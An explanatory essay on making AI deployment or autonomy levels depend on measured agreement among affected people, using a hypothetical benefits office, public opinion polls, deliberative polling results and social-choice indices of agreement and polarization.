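# Making AI deployment conditional on measured agreement among the people it affects

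## What it means to make deployment depend on agreement

An agreement condition is a rule that permits an AI system to operate, or to operate with a given degree of independence, only if measured agreement among a defined group of people reaches a set threshold. If agreement falls short, the system is not deployed, loses some of its independence or stops operating. The group usually comes from the affected people, meaning everyone whose interests the system materially affects, whether or not they use it. Ordinarily, the company that builds a system or the agency that buys it decides alone whether to deploy it, perhaps after running tests and taking legal advice.

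Two papers from spring 2026 formalize the idea using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn many individual preferences into one decision. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes that affected people decide in advance what standards a system must meet. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) studies a stricter case, in which every stakeholder must agree, each judging by their own minimum standard. Neither paper reports a trial with real people, so this section relies partly on an invented example.

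### A benefits office with three levels of autonomy

Imagine a city office that decides who receives social assistance. It buys an AI system that reads applications, and it can run that system in three ways:

1. **Suggesting.** An official reads the file, sees the AI's suggestion and decides.
2. **Sign-off.** The AI drafts the decision, which takes effect once an official approves it.
3. **Deciding alone.** Officials can read the logs and switch the system off, but they do not review individual cases.

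These settings for how much a system may do without a person's approval are called autonomy levels. Such scales are older than modern AI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In the benefits office, a system that needs sign-off matches the approver level, one that decides alone matches the observer level, and one that makes suggestions is closest to the operator level.

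Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. Even a very capable agent can be required to ask before every step. This makes a graded agreement condition possible. Claimants can agree to let the agent suggest decisions but not make them alone, and the office can comply without buying different software.

In this five-level scale, the user is whoever asks the agent to do something. In the benefits office that is the official, so the claimant does not appear on the scale at all. The levels are also hard to tell apart in practice. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of the approver role, and an official who clears two hundred drafts a day without reading them has moved the office from sign-off to letting the agent decide alone, though nobody agreed to that. Autonomy is hard to classify even on paper. *Whose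 Good, Whose Place?* (2026), on AI agents built for social good, reports a κ of only 0.56 for classifying it, where 1 is perfect agreement between raters and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Feng and colleagues suggest autonomy certificates, in which an outside body tests an agent and certifies the highest level of autonomy at which it will operate. The developer renews the certificate when the agent's tools or surroundings change. An agreement condition tied to autonomy levels would need something like this, because otherwise people would be voting on a stated level without evidence that the agent stays within it.

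### The six components

Suppose the city council adopts the following rule (the numbers are made up):

- **The group asked:** 1,000 people drawn at random from everyone who applied for assistance in the past two years.
- **The question:** for each level separately, "Should the office handle applications this way, rather than without the AI?"
- **The measure of agreement:** the share of respondents who answer yes.
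- **The threshold:** 50% for suggesting, 60% for sign-off, 75% for deciding alone.
- **The fallback state:** the highest lower level that still has its own required support or, if none has, officials working without the AI.
- **The way back:** the office may ask again after six months, once it has published what it changed.

Suppose the AI has been deciding alone for a year, and a new survey finds 71% support for letting it do so and 66% support for having officials sign off on its drafts. The drop in support for deciding alone to below 75% is the trigger, the measured event that changes what the system may do. Officials then go back to approving each draft.

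Changing any one component, such as the group surveyed, can change the outcome even if nobody's opinion changes. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, surveyed 3,249 people in the US and UK. In their representative US sample, respondents chose between a public servant and an AI that decided faster but wrongly rejected more applications, on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Claimants averaged 5.9 points lower than non-claimants. Because only about a fifth of the respondents were claimants, the overall average was nearly five points above theirs. A city that polled all its residents would mostly measure the views of non-claimants.

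The wording of the question matters as much. In the UK part of the same research, respondents leaned slightly towards human officials (a mean of 45.4) even when the AI was equally fast and accurate. In another part, 800 Americans chose repeatedly between two AI programs. This design shows how people trade speed against accuracy, but it doesn't let them refuse AI altogether, so an agreement condition based on it would record "support" even for a program that nobody wanted. The benefits-office question therefore specifies the status quo, the arrangement that continues if no agreement is reached. Choo and colleagues also note that people often judge a proposal against the system already in place.

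The share of people who answer yes is the crudest measure of agreement. Social choice theory has subtler indices, some of which distinguish a population with many views from one split into two camps. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026), on AI in public services, observes that conditions such as public trust matter but give a project team nothing it can act on directly. Any measure with a threshold gives the team a specific target, such as raising support for sign-off from 58% to 60%.

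Unanimity is the most demanding threshold, and Choo and colleagues work out what it takes. In their model each person gives every option a value between 0 and 1 and has a minimum bar. The decision-maker may also mix options, for instance by sending some share of cases to each. A person accepts a mixture if its average value, weighted by those shares, reaches the bar. One of their examples has three people and three options:

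| Person | Option A | Option B | Option C | Minimum bar | Mixture: 25% A, 60% B, 15% C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

Each option on its own falls below someone's threshold, but the mixture meets all three. Mixing has a drawback that the model leaves out. In a benefits office, it means that two claimants with identical files get different treatment by lot, and some would object to that whatever the average outcome. Measuring agreement can also take many questions. Choo and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of yes/no questions must grow at least in proportion to the number of people, because any unasked person might be the one who refuses. That is manageable for a dozen review teams but not for a city.

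Sometimes no mixture works. If one person insists that option A get at least 60% of cases and another insists on the same for option B, the search can stop, and Choo and colleagues conclude that the menu needs changing, for example by adding safeguards. Until then the fallback state applies, but it need not halt deployment entirely. *Beyond Model Readiness* sorts an institution's deficits into those that block deployment, those that confine it to a pilot and those that only call for monitoring. The benefits office could respond to weak support in the same graded way, such as by restricting the AI to simple renewals instead of lowering its autonomy everywhere.

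An office whose system fails the survey needs a way to try again, or a single bad result becomes a permanent ban. But if trying again is very easy, the office can keep asking until it gets the answer it wants. Requiring a real change before a new survey is a reasonable middle course, provided someone defines "real". The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, updated in June 2025, has a usable definition, though it was written for another purpose. It requires a new impact assessment when a department upgrades a system's analytical functioning or changes the population it serves, but not for security patches or routine maintenance.

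### Starting, continuing and resuming

An agreement condition can apply to a system's first deployment, its continued operation, or the end of a pause. Agreement may be calculated the same way in all three cases, but people are judging different things.

Before a system is first deployed, claimants can judge it only from a description and some forecasts, and if they do not agree to it, nothing changes for them. Once it is running, they can judge its actual decisions, and the office has reorganised its work around it. The wording of the rule then matters a great deal. If opinion divides evenly, "the system stops unless 60% support it" shuts the system down, while "the system stops if 60% oppose it" leaves it running.

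If a system's continued operation depends on agreement, someone or something must also start the next measurement. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) grades decision processes by how much power the people in charge have handed over. At level 3, a democratic process produces a binding decision, which may hold for a fixed period such as two years. At level 4, the authority also commits in advance to start such a process automatically when a stated condition occurs. A benefits office that surveys claimants only when its director chooses to has not reached level 4, and the director has good reason not to survey them in a bad year.

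Ending a pause reverses the position again, since the pause is now the status quo and a failed vote prolongs it. Pause clauses, which halt AI work until stated conditions are met, raise the same problem on a much larger scale. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats a consensus on sufficient conditions for continuing AI development as still to be reached, and proposes a survey of American and Chinese AI experts as a first step. It also encourages companies to turn their necessary conditions for releasing a model into sufficient ones. A necessary condition, such as "no release unless the tests are passed", doesn't set when a pause must end; that requires a sufficient condition, such as "if these things hold, work may resume". A survey of experts can establish what specialists believe about a risk, but not whether the people exposed to it agree to bear it.

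### Tests, legal authority and consultation

A safety threshold concerns the properties of the system. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, bars the deployment of models that reach a "High" capability threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to meet the higher "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. An internal group recommends the safeguards, and the company's leadership approves or rejects them. A system can pass or fail these tests regardless of whether most of the people it affects want it.

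Legal authorisation means approval by a body with the power to grant it. The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in its 2023 version, sorts automated decisions into four levels by how serious and reversible their effects are. At levels I and II, a system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision, and the system needs approval from the deputy head of the department (level III) or from the Treasury Board (level IV). Canada therefore already makes a system's autonomy depend on the impact of its decisions, but claimants' opinions of the system play no part in setting the level.

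Consultation is the practice most similar to an agreement condition, and the easiest to present as one. The public-participation federation IAP2 (2018) sorts forms of participation by what the organiser promises. Under "consult", the organiser promises to listen and to report how the input influenced the decision, while under "empower" the organiser promises, "We will implement what you decide." An agreement condition belongs under "empower", at least for the decision it covers.

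Amsterdam went through all three with an algorithm called Slimme Check ("Smart Check"). It labelled applications for social assistance as worth investigating or not, and an employee then checked the label, according to the Dutch algorithm register, algoritmes.overheid.nl. The city consulted its participation council, a body of up to 15 citizens and interest-group representatives, which advised stopping in March 2022, according to openresearch.amsterdam. The developers removed potentially discriminatory variables, and the city went ahead with a pilot in 2023. The algorithm appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. In November 2023 the responsible alderman ended the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination, and the city council agreed in April 2024.

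If the participation council's verdict had been binding, no applicant would have gone through the pilot. It is not obvious that this would have been better, because the views of fifteen people are a weak indication of what claimants want, and the pilot produced evidence that nobody had in 2022.

### Agreeing on the bar before building the system

Bachmann and colleagues combine agreement with testing. The affected people first decide whether anyone should develop an AI system for a given use. They can hold a yes/no vote, but Bachmann and colleagues concentrate on conditional approval, in which each person has minimum requirements that a system must meet. Before development begins, the group merges these requirements into one set of metrics with binding thresholds. For software that filters job applications, a metric might be bias against certain applicants, and the threshold the most bias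 the group will tolerate. The developer then builds and tests the system. If it is still unclear whether the system meets the thresholds, the affected people may have to decide that together too.

The later decision may be needed because tests can be inconclusive, as Amsterdam's bias analysis was. Bachmann and colleagues suggest voting methods for setting the requirements but none for this later decision, when developers will press hardest for approval.

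They point to multi-winner voting for choosing the metrics. This method picks a fixed number of items and can give each sizeable group some of what it wants. For setting the thresholds, they point to medians. Suppose five claimants name the highest rate of wrongful refusals they would tolerate: 1%, 2%, 4%, 5% and 10%. The median is 4%. If the strictest claimant exaggerates and says 0%, the median is still 4%, so that claimant gains nothing by exaggerating. But a 4% threshold is laxer than two of the five asked for. The unanimity rule of Choo and colleagues would set the threshold at 1%.

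Choosing metrics and thresholds jointly, ideally with guarantees of fairness, is an open problem, and Bachmann and colleagues know of no earlier work on it. Part of the difficulty is that a majority can accept each threshold separately but reject a system that only just meets both. Suppose three claimants care about wrongful rejections and waiting time. The first tolerates 2% and eight weeks, the second 8% and two weeks, and the third 5% and five weeks. The medians are 5% and five weeks, and two of the three claimants accept each number taken alone. But the first would reject a system that performs exactly at both limits because it makes too many wrongful rejections, and the second would reject it because it takes too long. Real preferences are more complicated because people trade one metric against another. The representative US sample of Dong and colleagues accepted, on average, 2.4 percentage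 points more wrongful rejections for each week saved.

Bachmann and colleagues do not settle who the affected people are in a given case or how much weight each group should carry, though they suggest that a deliberative council with expert advisers could decide the weights. They also leave open how people without technical training can form and express views on technical choices. Each new use of a system needs its own authorisation, so a benefits office that wanted to reuse its software for housing applications would have to get a new one. The proposal covers the decision to deploy but not monitoring afterwards. If the office's error rate rose in the third year, it would have to ask claimants again only if a further rule required it.

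## Whose agreement counts, and to what question

The city in the benefits-office example surveyed recent applicants. It could have surveyed taxpayers, caseworkers or people who need assistance but have never applied, and each group might have given a different answer. Philosophers of democracy have two main principles for choosing among such groups, both set out in Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* The all-affected principle gives a say only to those affected by a decision, and to all of them. The all-subjected principle does the same for those subject to the decision, which usually means those who must obey it. A third principle, which ties the vote to shared nationality or culture, has fewer defenders.

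The office's decisions bind claimants, so claimants count under either principle. If the software wrongly rejects a tenant's claim and the tenant falls behind on rent, the landlord is affected, but the office has no authority over him.

A vote cannot choose between the principles, because someone must first decide who takes part in it, and holding a second vote to decide that raises the same question again, without end. This is the boundary problem, which Goodin called the problem of "constituting the demos" (the people entitled to decide) in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007).

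The all-affected principle is also circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, and what they decide depends on who votes. Goodin avoids this by including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which comes close to including everyone in the world if applied consistently. The all-subjected principle includes fewer people because it counts only those under an existing authority, but it takes the reach of that authority for granted, which is often what is in dispute. Read literally, both principles also give votes to tourists and children.

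In practice, a legislature, a regulator or a company ends the regress by deciding who counts, which is how every electorate began. But the agreement condition does not check the power of whoever chooses the respondents, so they should at least publish their reasons and let excluded people object.

### Taxis, chatbots and data centres

Suppose a city will license driverless taxis only if the right people agree. Riders can decline the service by not booking it, but pedestrians are exposed to how the cars drive every time they cross a street. Taxi drivers may lose their living without ever encountering one. The all-affected principle includes all three groups. The all-subjected principle includes pedestrians because they must follow the city's traffic rules, but it gives taxi drivers no claim based on lost income. A driver from the next town who loses her airport trips has no vote.

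Some would call that the right result. A new shop does not need its competitors' permission to open, and established businesses could block almost anything if losing customers gave them a veto. But the drivers probably bear the largest individual losses. The city could ask road users whether the cars are safe enough and ask drivers about the terms of compensation.

For a general-purpose model with over a billion users, the number of people is less of an obstacle than finding a list to sample from. A random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three percentage points whether it represents a city or a continent, but the developer's list of accounts omits non-users, including job applicants whom an employer screens with the model. The all-subjected principle can be read as giving a say either to users, who accepted the terms of service, or to citizens of the country whose law governs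 the developer. The second reading would let one country's citizens decide for everyone else.

The choice of countries could easily decide the result. In polls that Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) ran with Meta, 88.7% of Nigerian participants in 2024 rated AI's impact on their lives as positive after discussion, compared with 47.2% of Americans in 2025. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. This would apply the all-affected principle on its largest scale, but the organisers would still have to decide how many seats each population gets.

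A data centre reverses the problem, because the heaviest burdens fall on few people. Neighbours live with the noise and the demand on local water and power, while distant users get slightly faster answers. If everyone affected has one vote, the users outvote the neighbours. Limiting the vote to residents of the planning district excludes the users, but also excludes a family just across the district line that hears the same noise.

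### Unequal stakes and absent people

One remedy is to weight votes by stake. Suppose 2,000 neighbours all oppose the data centre and a million distant users all want it. If each neighbour's vote counts 100 times as much as a user's, the neighbours hold only a sixth of the total weight. Each of their votes would have to count 500 times as much for the two groups to be equal. Measurements of noise or water use can't establish which of these weights is right, and both sides have reason to exaggerate their stake.

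A cruder method is to give equal votes to everyone whose stake is above some minimum and ignore the rest. The phrase "materially affected" already implies such a minimum but leaves it vague. Another method is to count each group separately, as Just Capital (2026) does in its quarterly polls of the American public, investors and corporate leaders on AI deployment. Separate counts need no weights, but someone must still decide what happens when the groups disagree.

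Some affected people cannot answer. Next year's benefit claimants do not yet know they will be claimants, and future generations do not exist. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, treats this as a separate boundary problem and mentions proxies as a possible answer. According to *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, the usual model of democracy, in which a vote adds up people's interests, can cope with future people only up to a point. Beyond that, it must give way to an epistemic model, in which a vote is a method for finding the right answer. On the epistemic view, today's claimants can stand in for next year's only to the extent that they are good judges of how the system will treat those future claimants.

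AI agents are a newer kind of proxy. In the experiment behind *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), people joined a policy discussion themselves and also had an AI agent argue their views for them. The researchers then asked them whether the agent had represented their opinions accurately, and whether it should defend those opinions or adapt them when new information comes up. An agent that adapts may agree to something the person it represents would have refused. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares simulated citizens with a real panel that deliberated in South Korea in 2017 on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each AI model, the researchers built 498 simulated citizens from survey records and had them debate in groups of six. Debate did not consistently bring the simulated citizens closer to the real panel's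 views than having each one reason alone. For people who cannot be asked, there is no real panel to check the simulation against.

A taxi drivers' union can read a safety report, bargain over conditions and answer again next year, which a one-off survey sample cannot do. But it represents only its members, and part-time drivers with the weakest protection may not belong. A neighbourhood association can overstate opposition if it mostly attracts people who already object. It seems sensible to let such bodies negotiate the terms and then measure support for those terms among everyone they claim to represent.

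Random selection avoids the membership problem. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that Snohomish County, Washington, brought together 40 randomly selected residents over three weekends to discuss how local government should use AI, and that they approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Forty people can write good recommendations, but they are too few to show reliably whether public agreement meets a percentage threshold, because a 60% yes vote would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

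### The level of autonomy developers accept

Even within one profession, the answer changes with the task. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, studied 448 software developers at Microsoft. For two or three areas of their work, the developers described in their own words where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. The researchers split the answers by task into 1,535 responses and assigned each to the highest level of autonomy that the developer would tolerate:

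1. The AI has no role.
2. The AI suggests, and the developer does the work.
3. The AI produces the work, which takes effect only after the developer approves it.
4. The AI decides and acts, and the developer may veto.
5. The AI decides and acts on its own.

Three language models sorted the answers under fixed rules, and each answer received the majority label. Two researchers re-coded a sample by hand, and their labels closely matched the majority labels.

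The median response was level 3, the equivalent of sign-off in the benefits office. Only 26% of responses went higher, 10% to level 4 and 16% to level 5. By type of work, the results were:

| Type of work | Median accepted level | Odds of accepting more autonomy, compared with development |
|---|---|---|
| Development (coding, bug fixing) | 3 | 1 |
| Quality and risk (testing, code review, security) | 3 | 1.67 |
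| Infrastructure and operations | 3 | 0.79 (not statistically significant) |
| Design and planning | 2 | 0.42 |
| Meta-work (mentoring, learning, documentation, communication) | 2 | 0.33 |

A company that asked its developers about "AI in your work" would probably find support for sign-off and apply it to all their work. For design work, however, at most half of the responses accepted that much AI involvement.

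The reasons also differ by how much is delegated to AI. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work. Those who identified strongly with a task were less willing to give up the final decision, while those who found the task demanding were more willing.

Who answers may matter more than what they are asked about. All the measured factors together, including type of work, explain about 7% of the variation in accepted autonomy, and adding stable differences between respondents raises this to 49%. Choudhuri and colleagues emailed 8,000 developers, and 14.9% responded. The researchers then discarded nearly half of the otherwise usable respondents because their written answers had too little content. Low response is common in this kind of work. For example, the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a national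 survey of 1,202 adults, had a response rate of 7.9%.

The count also covers responses rather than people, so a developer who named six tasks weighs more than one who named two. The developers are users of the AI, but customers who depend on the software are also affected, and nobody asked them how much checking they wanted.

### What 64% of Americans agreed to

The best-known figure for public agreement about advanced AI comes from a poll published alongside the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition until stated conditions are met. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of respondents oppose creating superhuman AI, either permanently or until someone has shown that it is safe and that people can control it, while 5% want it "as quickly as possible".

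Bryson Gillette, the firm that conducted the poll, gives a fuller account in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm surveyed 2,000 US adults online from 29 September to 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents read a description of superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that many researchers think such systems could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

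The 64% combines two answers. Thirty percent of respondents chose "never", and about 34% would accept development once someone had confirmed that the technology can be controlled and made safe. The two groups agree on a pause today but would disagree after that confirmation. If resuming development required 75% support, the pause would never end unless some of the 30% changed their minds, because everyone else makes up only 70%.

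The 5% figure is just as easy to misread. The Future of Life Institute's press release describes it as support for "the current status quo of unregulated development" and quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. But Bryson Gillette counted 16% of respondents as "bought in", a category that also includes those who favour development through normal business processes. That option describes the present at least as well as "as quickly as possible" does. Tegmark's 95% includes the people who favour normal business processes, along with the undecided.

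Accounts also differ on the condition for ending the pause. Bryson Gillette describes it as confirming that the technology can be controlled and made safe, whereas the press release refers to "scientific agreement" that it is. An expert survey could measure scientific agreement, but confirmation might mean a test or a regulator's certificate. Each of these would end the pause at a different time.

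Elsewhere in the poll, respondents rated several approaches separately and could support more than one. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported "unrestricted development", but heavily regulated development was the most popular approach. At least 52% must therefore have supported each, so some people supported both.

Other polls show how much the result depends on the wording. The Future of Life Institute cites two from spring 2025, by YouGov and Quinnipiac University. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* compares two from 2023, one of them by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI). *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal poll from 2026.

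| Poll of Americans | What respondents endorsed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AIPI, 2023 | Slowing down AI development | 72% |
| AIMS, 2023 | AI development is too fast | 49% |
| YouGov, March 2025 | AI will have a negative impact on society | 40% (positive: 29%) |
| Quinnipiac, April 2025 | AI will do more harm than good | 44% (the opposite: 38%) |
| Quinnipiac, April 2025 | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% |
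| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | "Slow, heavily regulated" development | 73% |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | An "immediate pause" until advanced AI is proven safe | 64% |
| Wall Street Journal, reported October 2026 | A pause in AI development and data-centre construction to allow for safeguards | 63% |
| Wall Street Journal, reported October 2026 | Immediate federal regulation | 57% |

The two polls from 2023 differ by 23 points on what seems to be the same opinion. This may be partly because 30% of the AIMS respondents called the pace fine and 19% were uncertain. When AIPI added more detail to its question, support for speeding up rose from 8% to 15%, while support for slowing down stayed at 72%.

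The Wall Street Journal result, as Austin describes it, combines two proposals. Someone worried about superintelligence and someone worried about electricity bills could both say yes, so a government acting on the 63% would not know which project to stop. Gallup found that Americans favour US advancement in AI and also prioritise safety rules, so campaigns for speed and for restraint could each cite part of the finding as support.

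These polls are reasonable evidence that most Americans want more caution. But they are poorly suited to deciding whether an agreement condition has been met, because none of them asked people to compare a particular system, at a particular level of autonomy, with a stated alternative.

### Opinion before and after deliberation

Most polls measure raw opinion, which is what people say without having studied the subject. People have little reason to study it, since one person's answer hardly ever changes the outcome. Informed opinion is what people think after they have read balanced material, questioned experts and heard other views.

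Selecting respondents who already know a lot about AI is no substitute, because the result depends on how their knowledge is measured. Bryson Gillette gave respondents a 16-item quiz on what AI can do. Among high scorers, 79% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But among people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development, one of the highest shares of any group.

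Deliberative polling tries to inform a representative sample instead. Participants answer a survey, read briefing materials that outside advisers have vetted, discuss the proposals in small groups, question experts with competing views, and then answer the survey again. A control group answers both surveys without taking part in the steps between them.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes such a poll on AI agents, the Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025. It involved six companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Cohere, and 503 people from the United States and India. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if the agent needed approval before finalising an action.

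A sister event in the same month, which Meta organised with the same lab, has detailed before-and-after figures. In it, 319 Americans considered how much AI glasses should do on their own. The three options correspond roughly to autonomy levels:

| Proposal | Support before → after | Opposition before → after | Don't know or no answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses decide when to capture content | 18.2% → 16.0% | 54.7% → 72.7% | 13.3% → 3.9% |
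| The glasses choose what to capture but ask first | 41.3% → 46.0% | 29.4% → 32.9% | 14.9% → 4.4% |
| The glasses capture only when the user directs them to | 72.5% → 85.5% | 8.5% → 3.4% | 10.0% → 1.9% |

Opposition to fully autonomous capture rose by 18 points after the deliberation, while support fell by only about two. Most of the rise was matched by a drop in the share of people who were undecided or in the middle. A rule that stops a system when 60% oppose it would have allowed autonomous capture before the deliberation but not after, whereas a rule requiring majority support would have blocked it both times.

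Among participants who had an opinion, support for the middle option barely changed, from 48.5% before deliberation to 48.1% after. Support appears to rise only when people with no opinion are included in the total, so an agreement condition has to specify whether "don't know" counts as a refusal. When participants imagined a world ten years ahead in which AI glasses are common, support for the same option fell from 46.9% to 40.5%. With a 45% threshold, the present-day version would pass only after deliberation (if people with no opinion are included), and the future version only before it. Neither change in the average rating was statistically significant, so both results could be due to chance.

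Totals like these also don't show whose views changed. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) compare people's rank order before and after deliberation, using Kendall's rank correlation. The value is 1 if everyone keeps their place relative to the others, even if the whole group shifts, and it falls as people change places. Two deliberations with the same totals can have very different correlations.

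Measured agreement also depends on which alternatives people are offered. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten of the more than a thousand people surveyed worldwide preferred AI systems that ask before acting in high-stakes settings, even if that makes them slower. Fewer than half of the Americans in the glasses poll supported glasses that ask first. The two surveys covered different populations and products, but they also offered different alternatives. People who dislike autonomous action will choose "ask first" over "act alone", and many of them will switch to "only when I say so" if it is available.

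It is unclear how informed the participants became. The share who could define an AI hallucination rose from 38.4% to 55.0%, but the share who knew what kind of data language models use rose only from 12.0% to 13.4%. One in five agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. The published comparison with the control group covers only demographics and starting views, so it shows that the participants were fairly typical at the outset but cannot establish that the deliberation caused the changes.

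The proposals also put every participant in the wearer's position, with phrases such as "my environment" and "I should control". Several participants worried about recording people without their consent, yet 67.9% ended up agreeing that people should decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public. All 319 participants are also bystanders whenever someone else wears a pair. Fewer might have agreed if the proposal had been that strangers may decide for themselves when to record them.

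## How social choice measures agreement and disagreement

The benefits office in the earlier example measures agreement as the share of claimants who answer yes. If 40% answer no, the office can't tell from that figure whether the objectors share one complaint or have many unrelated ones. Other measures can distinguish these cases, but they often give different results for the same opinions, and none is standard. Flater writes in *Measuring social consensus* that "there is no consensus on the definition of consensus". Some definitions depend on qualities such as unity, which may be impossible to measure, while others depend on vote counts.

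Social choice theory works with votes, which usually take one of two forms. On an approval ballot, a person answers yes or no to each option. In a ranking, a person puts the options in order of preference. The office's survey was an approval ballot with three options: suggesting, sign-off and deciding alone. If a claimant accepts all three, the ballot can't show which one they like best. A ranking would show that preference, but unless it included "no AI" as an option, it couldn't show that a claimant would refuse all three.

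### Rankings

Suppose ten claimants rank the three levels from best to worst:

- Six choose suggesting, sign-off, deciding alone.
- Three choose sign-off, suggesting, deciding alone.
- One chooses deciding alone, sign-off, suggesting.

The pairwise agreement index takes the difference between the shares of people who prefer each option in a pair, then averages these differences across all pairs. Six of the ten claimants prefer suggesting to sign-off and four prefer sign-off, a difference of 0.2. Nine prefer suggesting to deciding alone, and nine prefer sign-off to deciding alone, so both differences are 0.8. The average of all three is 0.6. The index is 1 if everyone submits the same ranking and 0 if every pair is tied.

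The Kemeny distance measures how far people are from the best compromise ranking. The distance between two rankings is the number of swaps of neighbouring options needed to turn one into the other, and the best compromise is the ranking with the smallest total distance to all the ballots. Here the best compromise is the order that six claimants chose. Three claimants are one swap away from it, and the last, who chose the exact reverse, is three swaps away. The total is 6 out of a possible 15 for ten people and three options, and 1 − 6/15 is again 0.6. *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2023) explains that the two measures correspond unless majority preferences run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

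Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz (2013) treated this index as a measure of cohesiveness. Hashemi and Endriss (2014) studied one minus the index as a measure of diversity, and Can, Ozkes and Storcken (2015) used the same quantity to measure polarization. Faliszewski and colleagues object that this quantity measures only disagreement. If half the claimants submit one order and half submit the reverse, every pair is tied and the index is 0. The same happens if all six possible orders are equally common, although nobody would call that population polarized.

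To tell these cases apart, they allow two compromise rankings instead of one and count each person's distance to the nearer one. If a population splits into two halves with opposite rankings, the total falls from its maximum to zero, because each half gets its own ranking. The polarization index is this fall as a share of the maximum. For the ten claimants, the best two rankings are the one that six people chose and the one that three chose. The remaining claimant is two swaps from the nearer ranking, so the total falls from 6 to 2 and polarization is 4/15, or about 0.27.

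The polarization index works poorly when there are few options. A population in which every ranking of the options is equally common should score near zero, but it scores 0.13 with 20 options, 0.23 with eight and, by the same formula, 0.56 with three. An office that asks only about three autonomy levels would have trouble distinguishing a polarized public from a mixed one.

### Approval ballots

*Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues, 2026) develops similar indices for yes/no answers. The simplest, approval agreement, averages |1 − 2 × share approving| over all options. Suppose 80% of claimants approve of suggesting, 65% approve of sign-off and 25% approve of deciding alone. The values are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5, which average 0.47. An option with 25% approval counts as much as one with 75%, because three-quarters of the people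 agree in both cases. For the same reason, the index is 1 if everyone rejects every option.

Central agreement compares each ballot with a majority ballot, which gives each option the answer that most people gave (here yes, yes, no). Among 100 claimants, 20 + 35 + 25 = 80 answers differ from it. The index divides 80 by roughly the largest number of differing answers possible at the same overall level of approval, here 130, and subtracts the result from 1, which gives 0.38. A third index, based on how often two randomly chosen ballots differ, gives 0.22. A rule that "agreement must reach 0.4" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the index.

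Faliszewski and colleagues prefer indices that adjust for the overall level of approval, because they want to compare elections in which people approve few options with elections in which they approve many. An agreement condition needs an index that reflects the level of approval, because that level is what the condition is meant to test. If 99% of claimants approved of each of the three autonomy levels, central agreement and the index based on pairs of ballots would both be 0, because the few objections would amount to as much disagreement as is possible at 99% approval.

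For diversity, the researchers sort voters into like-minded groups and measure how much disagreement remains inside them, averaging the results for one to five groups. For polarization, they split voters into two groups and measure how much higher agreement is within the groups than in the whole population. They prefer to base both on the correlation between ballots, which is 1 for identical ballots, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. They tested the indices on artificial populations of 60 voters and 60 options:

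| Population | Approval agreement | Correlation-based agreement | Diversity | Polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ballots identical | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two opposed camps | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Four separate camps | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Random ballots, each option approved half the time | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| Random ballots, each option approved a quarter of the time | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

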